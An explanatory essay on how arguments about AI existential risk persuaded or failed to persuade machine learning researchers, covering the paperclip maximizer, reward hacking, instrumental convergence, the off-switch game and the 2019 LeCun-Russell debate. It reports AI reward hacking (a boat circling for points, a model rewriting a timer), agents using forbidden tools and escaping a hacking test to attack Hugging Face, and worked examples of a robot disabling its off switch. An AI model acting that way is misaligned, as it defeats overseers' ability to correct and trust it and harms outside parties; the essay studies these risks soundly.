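# Which Arguments and Framings Moved Machine Learning Researchers on AI Risk

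## What it means for an argument to move a researcher

Machine learning researchers, who design and train artificial intelligence (AI) systems, disagree about whether more advanced systems could be catastrophic for humanity. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites estimates of this risk of 99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. For more than a decade, philosophers, computer scientists and campaigners have tried to persuade the doubters. Some researchers were persuaded, while others found the same arguments silly.

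By the end of 2014 the main arguments were in print, in a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and a short online reply by Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. But the best-known conversions did not come until 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), said publicly that they had come to take the danger seriously.

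Nine years is a long time for a persuasive argument to have little visible effect. Perhaps the arguments did very little, and the arrival of ChatGPT changed researchers' minds. Perhaps the arguments did change minds, but slowly. Or perhaps their effect depends on what the reader expects, because most of them are conditional: if people build a machine of a certain kind, it will be dangerous. A reader who expects that machine in a hundred years can accept all of this and carry on working as before. A fluent chatbot may give that reader a reason to expect the machine sooner, which philosophical arguments could not.

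### Some terms

Machine learning is a way of making software without writing out its rules. Engineers start with a program that contains many adjustable numbers, feed it examples, and let an automatic procedure adjust the numbers until the program's answers score well. That score is the training objective, which for a spam filter might be the share of messages it sorts correctly. The engineers choose the score and the examples, but they get whatever behaviour scores well, which may differ from what they intended.

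A language model is a machine learning system trained to predict the next fragment of a text. OpenAI's ChatGPT is a language model trained further to answer like a conversation partner.

Human-level AI means, loosely, a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. There is no agreed exact definition, and people who run surveys have noticed that forecasts change with the wording. Field used a stricter definition, AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. A researcher's timeline is their estimate of when human-level AI will arrive.

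The alignment problem is the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. A spam filter that pursues the wrong goal is a nuisance, so the case for existential risk requires further claims: that the system will be very capable, that people will not be able to correct it in time, and usually that this could happen soon enough to deserve attention now. Researchers who accept that the alignment problem is real often don't accept one of these further claims.

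"Machine learning researcher" here means someone who publishes or builds in the field, not someone hired by a laboratory or nonprofit to work on AI safety. Most safety staff were already worried about AI risk when they took the job, so their concern is poor evidence that an argument changed their minds. A convert is a researcher who publicly reports having gone from little concern about existential risk to serious concern.

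### Five things that "moved" can mean

When somebody claims that an argument moved a researcher, they might mean any of these, in rough order of what it costs the researcher:

1. The researcher found a text agreeable.
2. The researcher accepted the argument, that is, came to think the conclusion follows.
3. The researcher worried more than before.
4. The researcher signed a public statement.
5. The researcher changed what they work on.

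A text that researchers rate as convincing has not necessarily changed their views. Field gave each participant in a survey of AI experts one of four short texts at random, and readers rated a passage by Russell the most plausible and convincing of the four. He also asked them, before and after reading, how far they agreed with statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Whichever text people had read, their answers shifted too little for him to distinguish the change from chance. Only 87 people got past the reading, spread over the four texts, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect.

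A researcher can accept an argument about AI risk without becoming worried. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls that he read Russell's 2019 book before publication and understood its case "intellectually", yet kept his optimism and his research programme until 2023. Worry depends on how likely a researcher thinks a catastrophe is and how soon they think it could come. A change in the second judgment alone can make them much more frightened, even if their view of the alignment problem stays the same.

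A signature on a statement about AI risk doesn't show which argument persuaded the signer, or when. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, collected signatures for a single sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence doesn't explain how extinction would happen, so someone afraid of terrorists with a chatbot and someone afraid of a machine that resists being switched off could both sign it. The organizers partly intended this. They wrote in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that they wanted a short text to open up discussion, and that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. Russell had been giving the same warning for nine years when he signed.

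People can even sign a letter while doubting its proposal. When employees of the leading AI companies published a letter in 2026 asking for tools to slow development, one signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, commented that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, he signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admired the drafting because it let people join without endorsing any particular view of the risks.

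Of the five outcomes, changing one's work demands the most of a researcher and takes the longest to show up. It is probably the one that people trying to reduce the risk care about most. Field's participants spent under five minutes on their text, and a questionnaire given right afterward cannot register a change of career. A change of topic doesn't prove a change of belief either, since researchers also move for a grant, a supervisor, or a problem they enjoy. The five outcomes are ordered by how much they demand, but some researchers reach a later one without some or all of the earlier ones.

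### Argument, framing and messenger

An argument is a set of reasons for a conclusion, and it can be right or wrong. A framing is the words, examples and starting point used to present it, and the messenger is whoever presents it. All three can vary separately, as the history of one of Russell's arguments shows.

The argument is that a machine that pursues a stated goal very well will sacrifice anything the goal leaves out. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, put it first in terms of optimization. When a system has many variables to set and its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. He then put it as the story of King Midas, who gets what he asked for instead of what he wanted. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, later retold it with a household robot that cooks the cat because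 its owner wants a high-protein dinner and has forgotten to buy meat. The reasoning is the same in all three versions, but an engineer who has watched an optimizer do something absurd may accept the optimization version and dismiss the one about the cat, while a newspaper reader may well do the reverse.

The same words also came from a different messenger. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom directed at Oxford, reproduced Russell's passage on its website and introduced it as Russell describing "FHI's position". A machine learning researcher with little patience for philosophers might respond very differently if they read the passage as the opinion of a philosopher's institute rather than that of a Berkeley professor of computer science.

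Russell was replying to *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), which contains both a complaint about framing and an argument. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, had been chief scientist of a company that Google bought for its work on recognizing images. His complaint was about the way people spoke of AI. "The mythology is the problem, not the algorithms," he said, and he compared talk of a superintelligent threshold to religious talk of a god and an end of days. He also argued that if cheap drones started killing people, it would make little difference whether teenagers or software directed them, because the harm would come from the drones, and worrying about the software distracts from the political problem of controlling them. A defender can answer the drone example with reasons, for instance that software might design and deploy new weapons faster than anyone could ban the old ones. The comparison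 to religion is harder to rebut with reasons. A change of tone or speaker would do more, since the warnings Lanier was reacting to came from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk, neither of them an AI researcher.

This makes it hard to tell what moved a researcher. Field's four texts differed in argument, style and author, so the better rating for Russell's passage might reflect his reasoning, his dry tone or his reputation. The events of 2023 pose the same problem on a larger scale. A researcher who became worried in June 2023 had seen startling new systems, and had also seen two of the most respected people in the field endorse a case they had previously set aside.

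### From 2014 to 2026

The worry is older than 2014. Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, had warned in *Wired* in 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. But the modern debate among researchers mostly runs along this line:

- July 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*. He argues that a system far more capable than people would probably follow soon after human-level AI, and that people would find it very difficult to control.
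- 14 November 2014: the online magazine Edge publishes Lanier's attack on such warnings, to which Russell replies.
- October 2019: Russell makes his case at book length in *Human Compatible*.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- Spring 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, a stronger language model. Bengio signs an open letter urging more caution about anything more powerful, and he and Hinton begin to explain their change of mind in public.
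- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading laboratories, but no leaders from Meta, the owner of Facebook.
- July 2026: more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies, Meta's among them, sign *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support international work on the means to slow automated AI development.
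- 30 November 2026: four years to the day after ChatGPT, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for the US government to have the power to halt development temporarily. Hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI propose limits on how capable AI should become relative to people, as The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reported.

Headlines have made the later entries less clear. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, described the July letter as urging the government to slow development, but the signatories had asked for the ability to do so later if necessary. Some staff do want to go further. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, describes employees at OpenAI and Anthropic who want to stop training new models entirely. It also reports that the White House adviser David Sacks was suspicious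 of the executives' appeals and called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford but startups cannot. Whatever Amodei's motives in 2026, he was not newly persuaded, since he had also signed the 2023 statement.

### The kinds of evidence

Researchers and campaigners have used several methods to study persuasion on AI risk, and the results often look contradictory because each method measures a different level of persuasion. The table lists the outcome each method mostly records and the method's main weakness.

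| Kind of evidence | What it mostly records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Converts' own accounts | Worry and changed work | People reconstruct their reasons afterwards, and those who stayed unmoved seldom write an essay about it |
| Interviews with researchers | Acceptance and objections | The interviewer usually supplies the arguments, with no comparison group |
| Reports from outreach organizers | Liking and interest | Organizers judge their own efforts by the people who turned up |
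| Reading tests with researchers | Liking and short-term shifts in belief | Few readers, questioned minutes after reading |
| Message tests with the general public | Worry and support for action | The public may respond to different things than researchers do |
| Large surveys of AI authors | Worry at one date | An answer does not reveal which argument, if any, produced it |

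## Objectives that leave something out, and the paperclip story

A reader can check Russell's claim about extreme values by hand. In the passage FHI reprinted, the system sets n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, so it can set the others to whatever values help the objective most.

Consider a small example with n = 2 and k = 1. A farm has 10 units of water a day. The farmer puts x units on the crops and leaves y in the river, so x + y ≤ 10, and neither number can be negative. She asks a program to maximize x. The program sets x to 10 and y to 0, and the river runs dry, because any water left in the river would mean less for the crops.

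She cares about the river too, but she didn't mention it. Suppose that x × y measures how satisfied she is with the result. The best split is then 5 and 5, which scores 25. Here is what happens under various instructions:

| What the program does | x | y | Farmer's satisfaction (x × y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits the water evenly | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Starts from there and manages to raise x by 1 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
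| Maximizes x | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximizes x but leaves at least 2 in the river | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Maximizes x + ½y | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The farmer loses one point out of 25 when a weak optimizer pursues the wrong objective and everything when a perfect one does, which is why Russell's concern becomes more serious as AI improves. In the last row, she gives the river half the weight of the crops, and the answer doesn't change. In the row above, she sets a minimum for the river, and the program leaves exactly that amount. That minimum doesn't protect her neighbour's well if she forgot to include it.

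Russell wrote only that this "often" happens. If the crops needed the river, so that x could never exceed 2y, the program would leave a third of the water in the river. If the river didn't compete with the crops at all, draining it wouldn't help meet the objective. So the argument applies when the thing left out uses up something that the objective could use. For a program that controls one farm, few things meet that condition, but Russell and Bostrom both think that for a vastly capable system nearly everything would, since nearly everything contains matter and energy.

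### Why engineers recognize it

People who train machine learning systems often run into small versions of this problem. They want something vague, such as a well-driven boat or a helpful answer, but the training objective has to be a number. Engineers call that number a loss if training aims to lower it and a reward if training aims to raise it. According to Goodhart's law, a saying from economics, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't want.

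The boat is a real case. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described it in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). They trained a program to play CoastRunners, a racing game, by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself toward those that earn reward. Human players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the program's reward was the game's points, which come from hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but its score was still about 20% higher on average than human players' scores. In the farm example's terms, points were x and finishing the race was y.

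METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, described a more recent case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to make a program run faster, and the model rewrote the timer so that it always showed a fast result.

Many researchers therefore readily accept the first half of Russell's argument, but their familiarity with the problem may not make them worry about it. Clark and Amodei could watch their boat burn and then change the reward. An engineer who has fixed twenty such bugs may reasonably expect to fix the next one. A catastrophe would require a system whose first bad result does great harm, or one that hides its bad results well enough that nobody looks for them.

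### The paperclip maximizer

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) introduced the paperclip story, which most people now associate with this worry. The paper is only a few pages long and mentions paperclips just twice, and Bostrom called it a "cartoonish sketch".

The first time, he argues that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence, he says, could have a completely arbitrary sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change it. The second time, he describes how a well-meaning team of programmers could make a big mistake in designing the goal system, so that the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

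The main point was that intelligence does not determine goals. Bostrom later called this the orthogonality thesis in *The superintelligent will* (2012). It holds that, with some caveats, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it could ultimately want. The thesis is about which minds are possible and doesn't address which ones people are likely to build.

Paperclips suited the story because they are dull. According to *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), an encyclopedia-style entry, nobody is likely to give a machine this goal, and it lacks the emotional weight of curing cancer or winning wars. But many readers took the story as a forecast, which invites the question of why anyone would build such a machine. An article that Innovation Toronto reposted as *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control* ran under the heading "Frankenstein's paperclips"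 and called the scenario "apparently silly" before granting that it had a serious point.

Bostrom is partly to blame. His second passage does describe something that might happen, but he never explains what mistake would lead well-meaning programmers to paperclips. In the next sentence he gives a much more plausible example, a superintelligence that brings about a world we would now call desirable but that turns out to be a false utopia, because something essential to human flourishing has been permanently lost. This is Russell's argument without the algebra, since the goal is nearly right but leaves something out. Engineers have seen goals like that, but none has accidentally asked a system to turn the solar system into paperclips.

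Rather than call for a halt, Bostrom concluded that the way to minimize overall risk was to build superintelligence, with great care, "as soon as possible", because it could help with other dangers such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

### How researchers received it

Russell used the paperclip story to criticize his own field. In an essay for Edge, he wrote that being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions. A machine that cares only about paper clips may invent incredible technologies, "but its decisions are still just plain dumb". He argued that AI researchers have followed economists in treating the utility function, the quantity that a system maximizes, as given from outside. When the result is awful, they blame the utility function and say that the system decided perfectly well, though we would blame a person who behaved that way.

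Russell's lecture slides list "Make paper clips" between "Calculate pi" and "Cure cancer" as examples of goals that could go wrong. The third is harder to dismiss because somebody might actually tell a machine to cure cancer.

Schneier and Raghavan (2026), a security specialist and a computer scientist rather than machine learning researchers, still defended the story in *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*. They treated the paperclip maximizer as the far end of a scale that starts with ordinary software. An AI agent, meaning a model that can use tools and act without checking back, can't turn the planet into paper clips today, but it might buy a million of them with your credit card.

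On the other side, Yann LeCun has made much the same objection for years. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, quotes a Facebook post that LeCun labelled as not entirely serious. In it, LeCun said that robots taking over the world would require "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes", and compared it to building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. He was sharper in a 2019 online exchange, which Ben Pace preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. LeCun wrote that the scenario belonged to a fantasy world where people are smart enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

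LeCun does agree with Russell about what happens when engineers leave something out of an objective. He told the AI Podcast that HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was neither good nor evil but an example of value misalignment. People gave HAL an objective without constraints such as not killing anyone. The farm example has the same flaw, except that the objective omits the river instead of the astronauts. LeCun and Russell disagree about whether competent engineers would make this mistake and how hard it is to include everything that matters.

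Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who has worked on AI since the 1980s, disputes an earlier step in the argument. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she argued that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea that pure rationality can be separated from the emotions and cultural biases that shape people's objectives. If she is right, it may be impossible to build a machine with general intelligence and an arbitrary goal.

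### Would a superintelligence be that stupid?

A common reaction to the paperclip story is that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to see that paperclips are pointless. Mitchell's objection is the best version of this reaction.

In its simple form, the reaction that an intelligent machine would see paperclips as pointless fails, because the machine has no reason to follow the human standards behind that judgment unless its goal already includes them. Bostrom argues that a system chooses among its options by how well each one serves its current goals. Replacing the paperclip goal with a nobler one would lead to fewer paperclips, so the change is bad by the system's current goal, and more intelligence would only make that clearer to it.

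Mitchell's form of the objection is harder to answer, because she doubts that a system's goals can be separated from its intelligence. Bengio answers a similar doubt in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*. He says that people are extremely good at adopting new goals, as they do when they join a company, and that AI researchers routinely change the goals of learning machines, which is how winning at Go can become a machine's only goal. This is a good reply for Go, but Mitchell can say that a Go program has no general intelligence, and that general intelligence may need to develop together with something like human concerns.

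In 2003, Bostrom also limited his argument to systems with "a clearly identified top goal", which he said humans may not have. He recommended deliberately giving a superintelligence such a goal so that a friendly machine would stay friendly. Twenty years later, engineers instead trained language models to imitate human text and then to give approved answers, and nobody can locate a top goal in them. The paperclip maximizer therefore shows that a highly intelligent system can have a worthless goal, but it is weak evidence about what today's training methods will produce.

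### Would anyone run it?

LeCun objects that the people building AI would not be so careless. He told TIME that the doomsayers reason like someone in 1960 who proposes to build the first transatlantic jet, skip the tests, put a thousand people in it and hope that it doesn't blow up. Airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering, and he expects AI to do the same. In the 2019 exchange, he argued more specifically that any sane designer would include what he called safeguard terms in the objective, and would keep some way of adding new ones when unforeseen bad behaviour turned up. He noted that humans already do this to each other with education and laws.

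Bengio's *FAQ* uses laws to argue the opposite. Societies have long tried to write down what they want, yet corporations still find loopholes, and richer ones find more. Fossil fuel companies, an example he takes from Russell, did enormous harm by pursuing profit, an objective that leaves out the climate. In the farm example, each law is another minimum, like the 2 units in the river, and protects only the thing it names.

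Corporations are an awkward example for the worried side too. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list of arguments with short rebuttals, notes that the case against competent agents with the wrong goals seems to apply equally to human groups such as corporations, which have not wiped anybody out. Bengio's *FAQ* answers that people have roughly comparable intellects, so many weak people can combine, for instance in a democracy, to restrain a few strong ones. He expects a slight misalignment to do far more damage when one party is much more intelligent than the rest. This seems right to me as far as the comparison goes, but it makes the argument depend on the size of the intelligence gap rather than on the objective. LeCun expects engineers to approach that gap gradually.

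Bengio also trusts people's judgment less than LeCun does. He rejects the suggestion that nobody builds something they know is unsafe, replying that people can be greedy, malicious or mistaken. He cites the Trinity test of 1945, when physicists set off the first atomic bomb despite some uncertainty about whether it might ignite the atmosphere.

A more recent case is relevant to both views. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Register, in *OpenAI-Hugging Face attack doesn't mean agents are evil* (2026), stressed that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them. The security researcher Renato Marinho took this as a reason for calm. The case is less reassuring as a test of LeCun's claim, because a leading company had a sensible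 reason to run a very capable system without its safeguards, and an outside company was harmed. METR reported in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scorer worked, which makes it similar to the burning boat example. But OpenAI also noticed and moved to contain the agents, which is roughly how LeCun expects engineering to go.

### Understanding what people mean

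For a long time, computers took requests too literally, like the genie in the old stories. Schneier and Raghavan repeat a joke about this from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores. Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, is told that there is, can't find it, and learns that it is in the cells of the eggplant. A current language model would rarely make that mistake, because it was trained on an enormous amount of human conversation and can usually infer that the person is thirsty.

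A sceptic in Bengio's *FAQ* therefore raises the third objection, that if a superhuman AI can understand our needs and values, we can tell it not to harm humanity, and the alignment problem is "a non-problem".

Neither Bostrom nor Russell assumed that the machine would misunderstand people. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that people could ask a superintelligence to work out what they really meant by a request, so that clumsy wording would do less harm. Russell ended his essay for Edge with reasons for optimism, including the vast record people have left of what they do and how they feel about it. He also argued that learning human values seemed no harder in principle than learning how the rest of the world works. He pictured machines that would talk with us at length and read our literature and history before taking any serious action.

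The usual reply to the sceptic is that understanding an intention differs from pursuing it. Bengio writes that even if a dangerous AI knows what we want, "this doesn't mean that it will do what we want". Similarly, a tax adviser may know exactly what the legislature intended and still advise a client to use a loophole.

The reply is logically sound, and some evidence now supports it. In METR's 2025 account of reward hacking, the models that cheated on its tasks could recognize that users would not want the cheating, and they disavowed such strategies when asked. Schneier and Raghavan mention another experiment in which AI systems under pressure used tools they had been explicitly told not to use, something misunderstanding can hardly explain.

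Bengio suggests why the gap might arise in language models. Companies train them partly on human annotators' ratings, which reward a model for pleasing and convincing the annotators, not necessarily for telling the truth. Approval (x) and truth (y) rise together much of the time, because annotators like true answers. But when an annotator can't tell whether an answer is true, a confident falsehood may score just as well.

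The reply does not show that the gap is large or will grow. Most of the time, people ask a language model for something and get more or less what they meant. Understanding also helps with the original problem. In 2014 Russell's designer had to write down everything that mattered as a formula. Designers can now describe a goal in ordinary language and have one model judge whether another has met the spirit of it. The judge's verdict then becomes the score, so Goodhart's law still applies, but a judge that can take rivers into account is a better start than an objective that includes only crops. Bengio also answered that it is difficult to make AI systems understand our intentions at all, which is less convincing now.

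So the reply refutes the claim that alignment is not a problem, but a researcher could accept everything in Russell's passage and still hold that language models have made the problem a good deal easier. How much easier depends on how often capable systems act against intentions that they demonstrably understand, and Schneier and Raghavan complain that no major benchmark measures this. They want one for agents in everyday use, with people judging what a reasonable person would have meant by each request. They add that it would have to count stalling and refusing as failures too, since a model could otherwise avoid failing by never doing the task.

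LeCun's plan of adding new terms as problems appear would cover many of these cases, but it requires the people in charge to notice each problem while they can still change the system.

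## Self-preservation and other subgoals

An older argument gives a reason to expect that a capable machine would try to stop people from correcting it, whatever its goal.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a system with a harmless goal can still do harm, because nearly every goal leads to the same few drives. He defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless the designers deliberately counteract it. His list included improving itself, protecting its goals from modification, protecting itself from harm, and acquiring resources.

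In 2012 Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, a term many AI experts have never heard. An instrumental subgoal is an aim, such as staying switched on, that is useful for reaching almost any final goal. Bostrom argued that because things such as survival, resources and better technology would help an agent with a wide range of goals, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Critics have mostly disputed whether this conclusion follows from the premise.

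Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, imagined a machine that turns the planet into computers in order to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. Russell gave a much more modest example in 2016, when he wrote that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Since people would ask a robot for coffee, his example avoids the complaint that nobody would give a machine such a silly goal. Hinton has also used the idea of subgoals to explain his worry.

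### The coffee calculation

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering a cup of coffee and 0 otherwise. There is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. The robot can disable its off switch before it sets out, which lowers its reward by 0.01 because of the time and battery used.

| Choice | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90 |
| Disable the switch | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 |

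A pure maximizer disables the switch. Nobody gave it a survival instinct, and it gains nothing from staying on except the coffee.

Disabling the switch earns the machine more whenever the chance of being switched off is larger than the share of the reward it loses by disabling it. If that chance were only 0.5%, leaving the switch alone would earn 0.995, and disabling it would earn less because of the battery used. A more capable machine would presumably lose less reward when removing risks, so the argument, like Russell's argument about extreme values, becomes more worrying as AI improves. The calculation also assumes that nothing except coffee affects the reward, and most of LeCun's reply concerns that assumption.

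### The off-switch game

Russell also helped work out a remedy. In 1951 Alan Turing suggested that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-authored, examined when a machine would have a reason to allow this.

Their game has a human and a robot. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but isn't sure what that is. It has a plan that may be good or bad for the human, and it has three options. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

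Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits, and the human knows what is good for her, she approves the good plan and stops the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore does better by leaving the off switch working, because the human's decision gives it information it lacks.

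Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds for any belief the robot has, as long as the human is rational and the robot thinks the plan could turn out well or badly. But a robot that is certain of its goal gains nothing by waiting, and does worse if the human ever makes a mistake. In the example above, the robot should wait only if the human makes the wrong decision less than 40% of the time, which is the robot's own chance of being wrong. If the robot were 95% sure of its plan, the human would have to be wrong less than 5% of the time. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

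Designers can't fix this by making the robot as unsure as possible. A robot with no idea what people want is useless, and the loss grows with the number of options it has. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also pointed out that the robot in their game learns about the human's wishes only through the switch. If it had other sources of information, it might do best to disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide.

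*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and called the original's assumptions about both typically unrealistic. That criticism affects the calculations for fallible humans but not the proof for a rational human. A more basic limit is that the robot in the game already aims at the human's good, and building a machine with that aim is most of the alignment problem. So the game supports Russell's claim that a machine unsure of its objective is safer than one with a fixed objective, but it doesn't show how to build the safer machine.

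### The exchange of 2019

On 26 September 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Humans have both, they wrote, because we evolved as often violent primates, but intelligence does not itself produce a wish for power. They pointed to orangutans, which are clever but mostly solitary, and said that dominance in animals seems to follow testosterone more than brains. They argued that AI systems had no need to evolve a survival instinct because they never went through natural selection. They considered weapons and lost jobs more serious concerns.

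LeCun posted the article on Facebook, which led to one of the few direct public debates on this point among leading researchers. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange.

A commenter named Elliot Olds first objected that the worried side does not rely on instincts. An AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown because shutdown would end the money-making. Russell then described a small formal problem in which an agent gets reward only for fetching coffee, a human has some chance of switching it off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best solution includes pressing the button. Russell said that nobody could address this point, because it was "a simple mathematical observation".

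When Bengio asked LeCun for his answer, LeCun replied that he understood the argument perfectly well but thought it irrelevant, because competent designers would add safeguards. He also said that the robot in the example above would have no reason for self-preservation once it had delivered the coffee. This is true if its task is to deliver one cup, but not if it has to keep an office supplied with coffee. LeCun added that physical attacks can destroy even a superintelligent machine, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent person. He also argued that a second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialized machines beat general ones.

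Zador disputed the claim that removing the human is the best solution. He argued that killing people is risky because others will retaliate, and they might build protector robots at least as well armed as the coffee robot. In the coffee calculation, if attacking the human brought a 20% chance of destruction, the expected reward would fall to 0.80, and the robot would do better to accept the risk of being switched off. Zador added that a robot powerful enough to ignore retaliation would have endless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch.

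Russell answered that he had only described the best solution to the problem as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid. He seems clearly right about this, because Zador had shown that a coffee robot need not kill anyone, but under Zador's alternative people would still have no control over the robot.

### Safeguard terms

One of LeCun's safeguard terms could subtract 1 from the coffee robot's reward if it disables the switch. The value of disabling the switch then falls from 0.99 to −0.01, so the robot leaves it alone. But if the robot can lock the kitchen door so that nobody can reach the switch, and doing so lowers its reward by only 0.02, locking the door is worth 0.98 unless the designer also penalized that. Richard Mallah, who joined the thread, made this objection in general terms, saying that there are too many caveats to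 add one by one, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before they have got it sufficiently right.

A designer might instead reward the robot for accepting a switch-off. If the reward is 1, the same as for the coffee, the robot has no reason to resist. If the reward is larger, the robot should try to get someone to press the switch. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an earlier attempt by Nate Soares and others to solve this problem at best left the robot indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

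When LeCun asked why anyone would build machines with the wrong values, Russell answered that people do it all the time, and gave the example of social media systems that maximize clicks. LeCun, who worked at Facebook, responded that the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had since stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said this supported his point, because Facebook's system was not especially clever but reached billions of people, and the company had given it the wrong objective.

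This example could reasonably be read as supporting both Russell and LeCun. Engineers chose a bad objective for a powerful system, as Russell said they would, then noticed and changed it, as LeCun said they would. LeCun then said he thought they agreed that nobody can predict all the effects of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be open to change, and people must change them when something goes wrong. He thought they still disagreed about how likely people are to accidentally build a system that is powerful enough to threaten humanity and has a bad objective they somehow can't modify. But Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell had tried to explain why people might be unable to modify such an objective. Russell proposed avoiding the problem by having machines treat their objectives as uncertain and leave alone any part of the world whose value to people is unclear.

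LeCun also thought the debate was premature. He said that until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels". In his view, essentially no AI system of the day was autonomous, because engineers trained systems in advance and the systems then carried out their task without using any objective.

Bengio, trying to summarize the debate, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the alignment problem, while Russell would not accept even the remaining risk. He agreed with Russell that a more powerful agent can exploit flaws in its objective more easily and do more damage. But he thought that AI able to foil people's efforts to set its objectives was "probably not in the near future". So in 2019 he already accepted much of the argument that he would cite with alarm four years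 later, but he was calm because he thought the danger was not near. LeCun accepted the mathematics but denied that it described any machine a sensible person would build, so a better proof would not have changed his mind.

### The power-seeking theorems

About two months after the exchange, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave a better proof. It set out the first formal theory of when the best way to pursue a goal involves keeping control. The published text cites LeCun and Zador among those who suspect that the worry comes from imagining machines as people.

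They worked with Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning. Each one has a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

Suppose an agent can end up off, in the kitchen, or in the library. If it switches off, it stays off. If it stays on, it can pick either room. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these three states, and "off" gets the highest reward in two of them. In the other four, an agent that cares about its long-run reward avoids being off. With 99 rooms instead of two, "off" gets the highest reward in only one of every hundred assignments.

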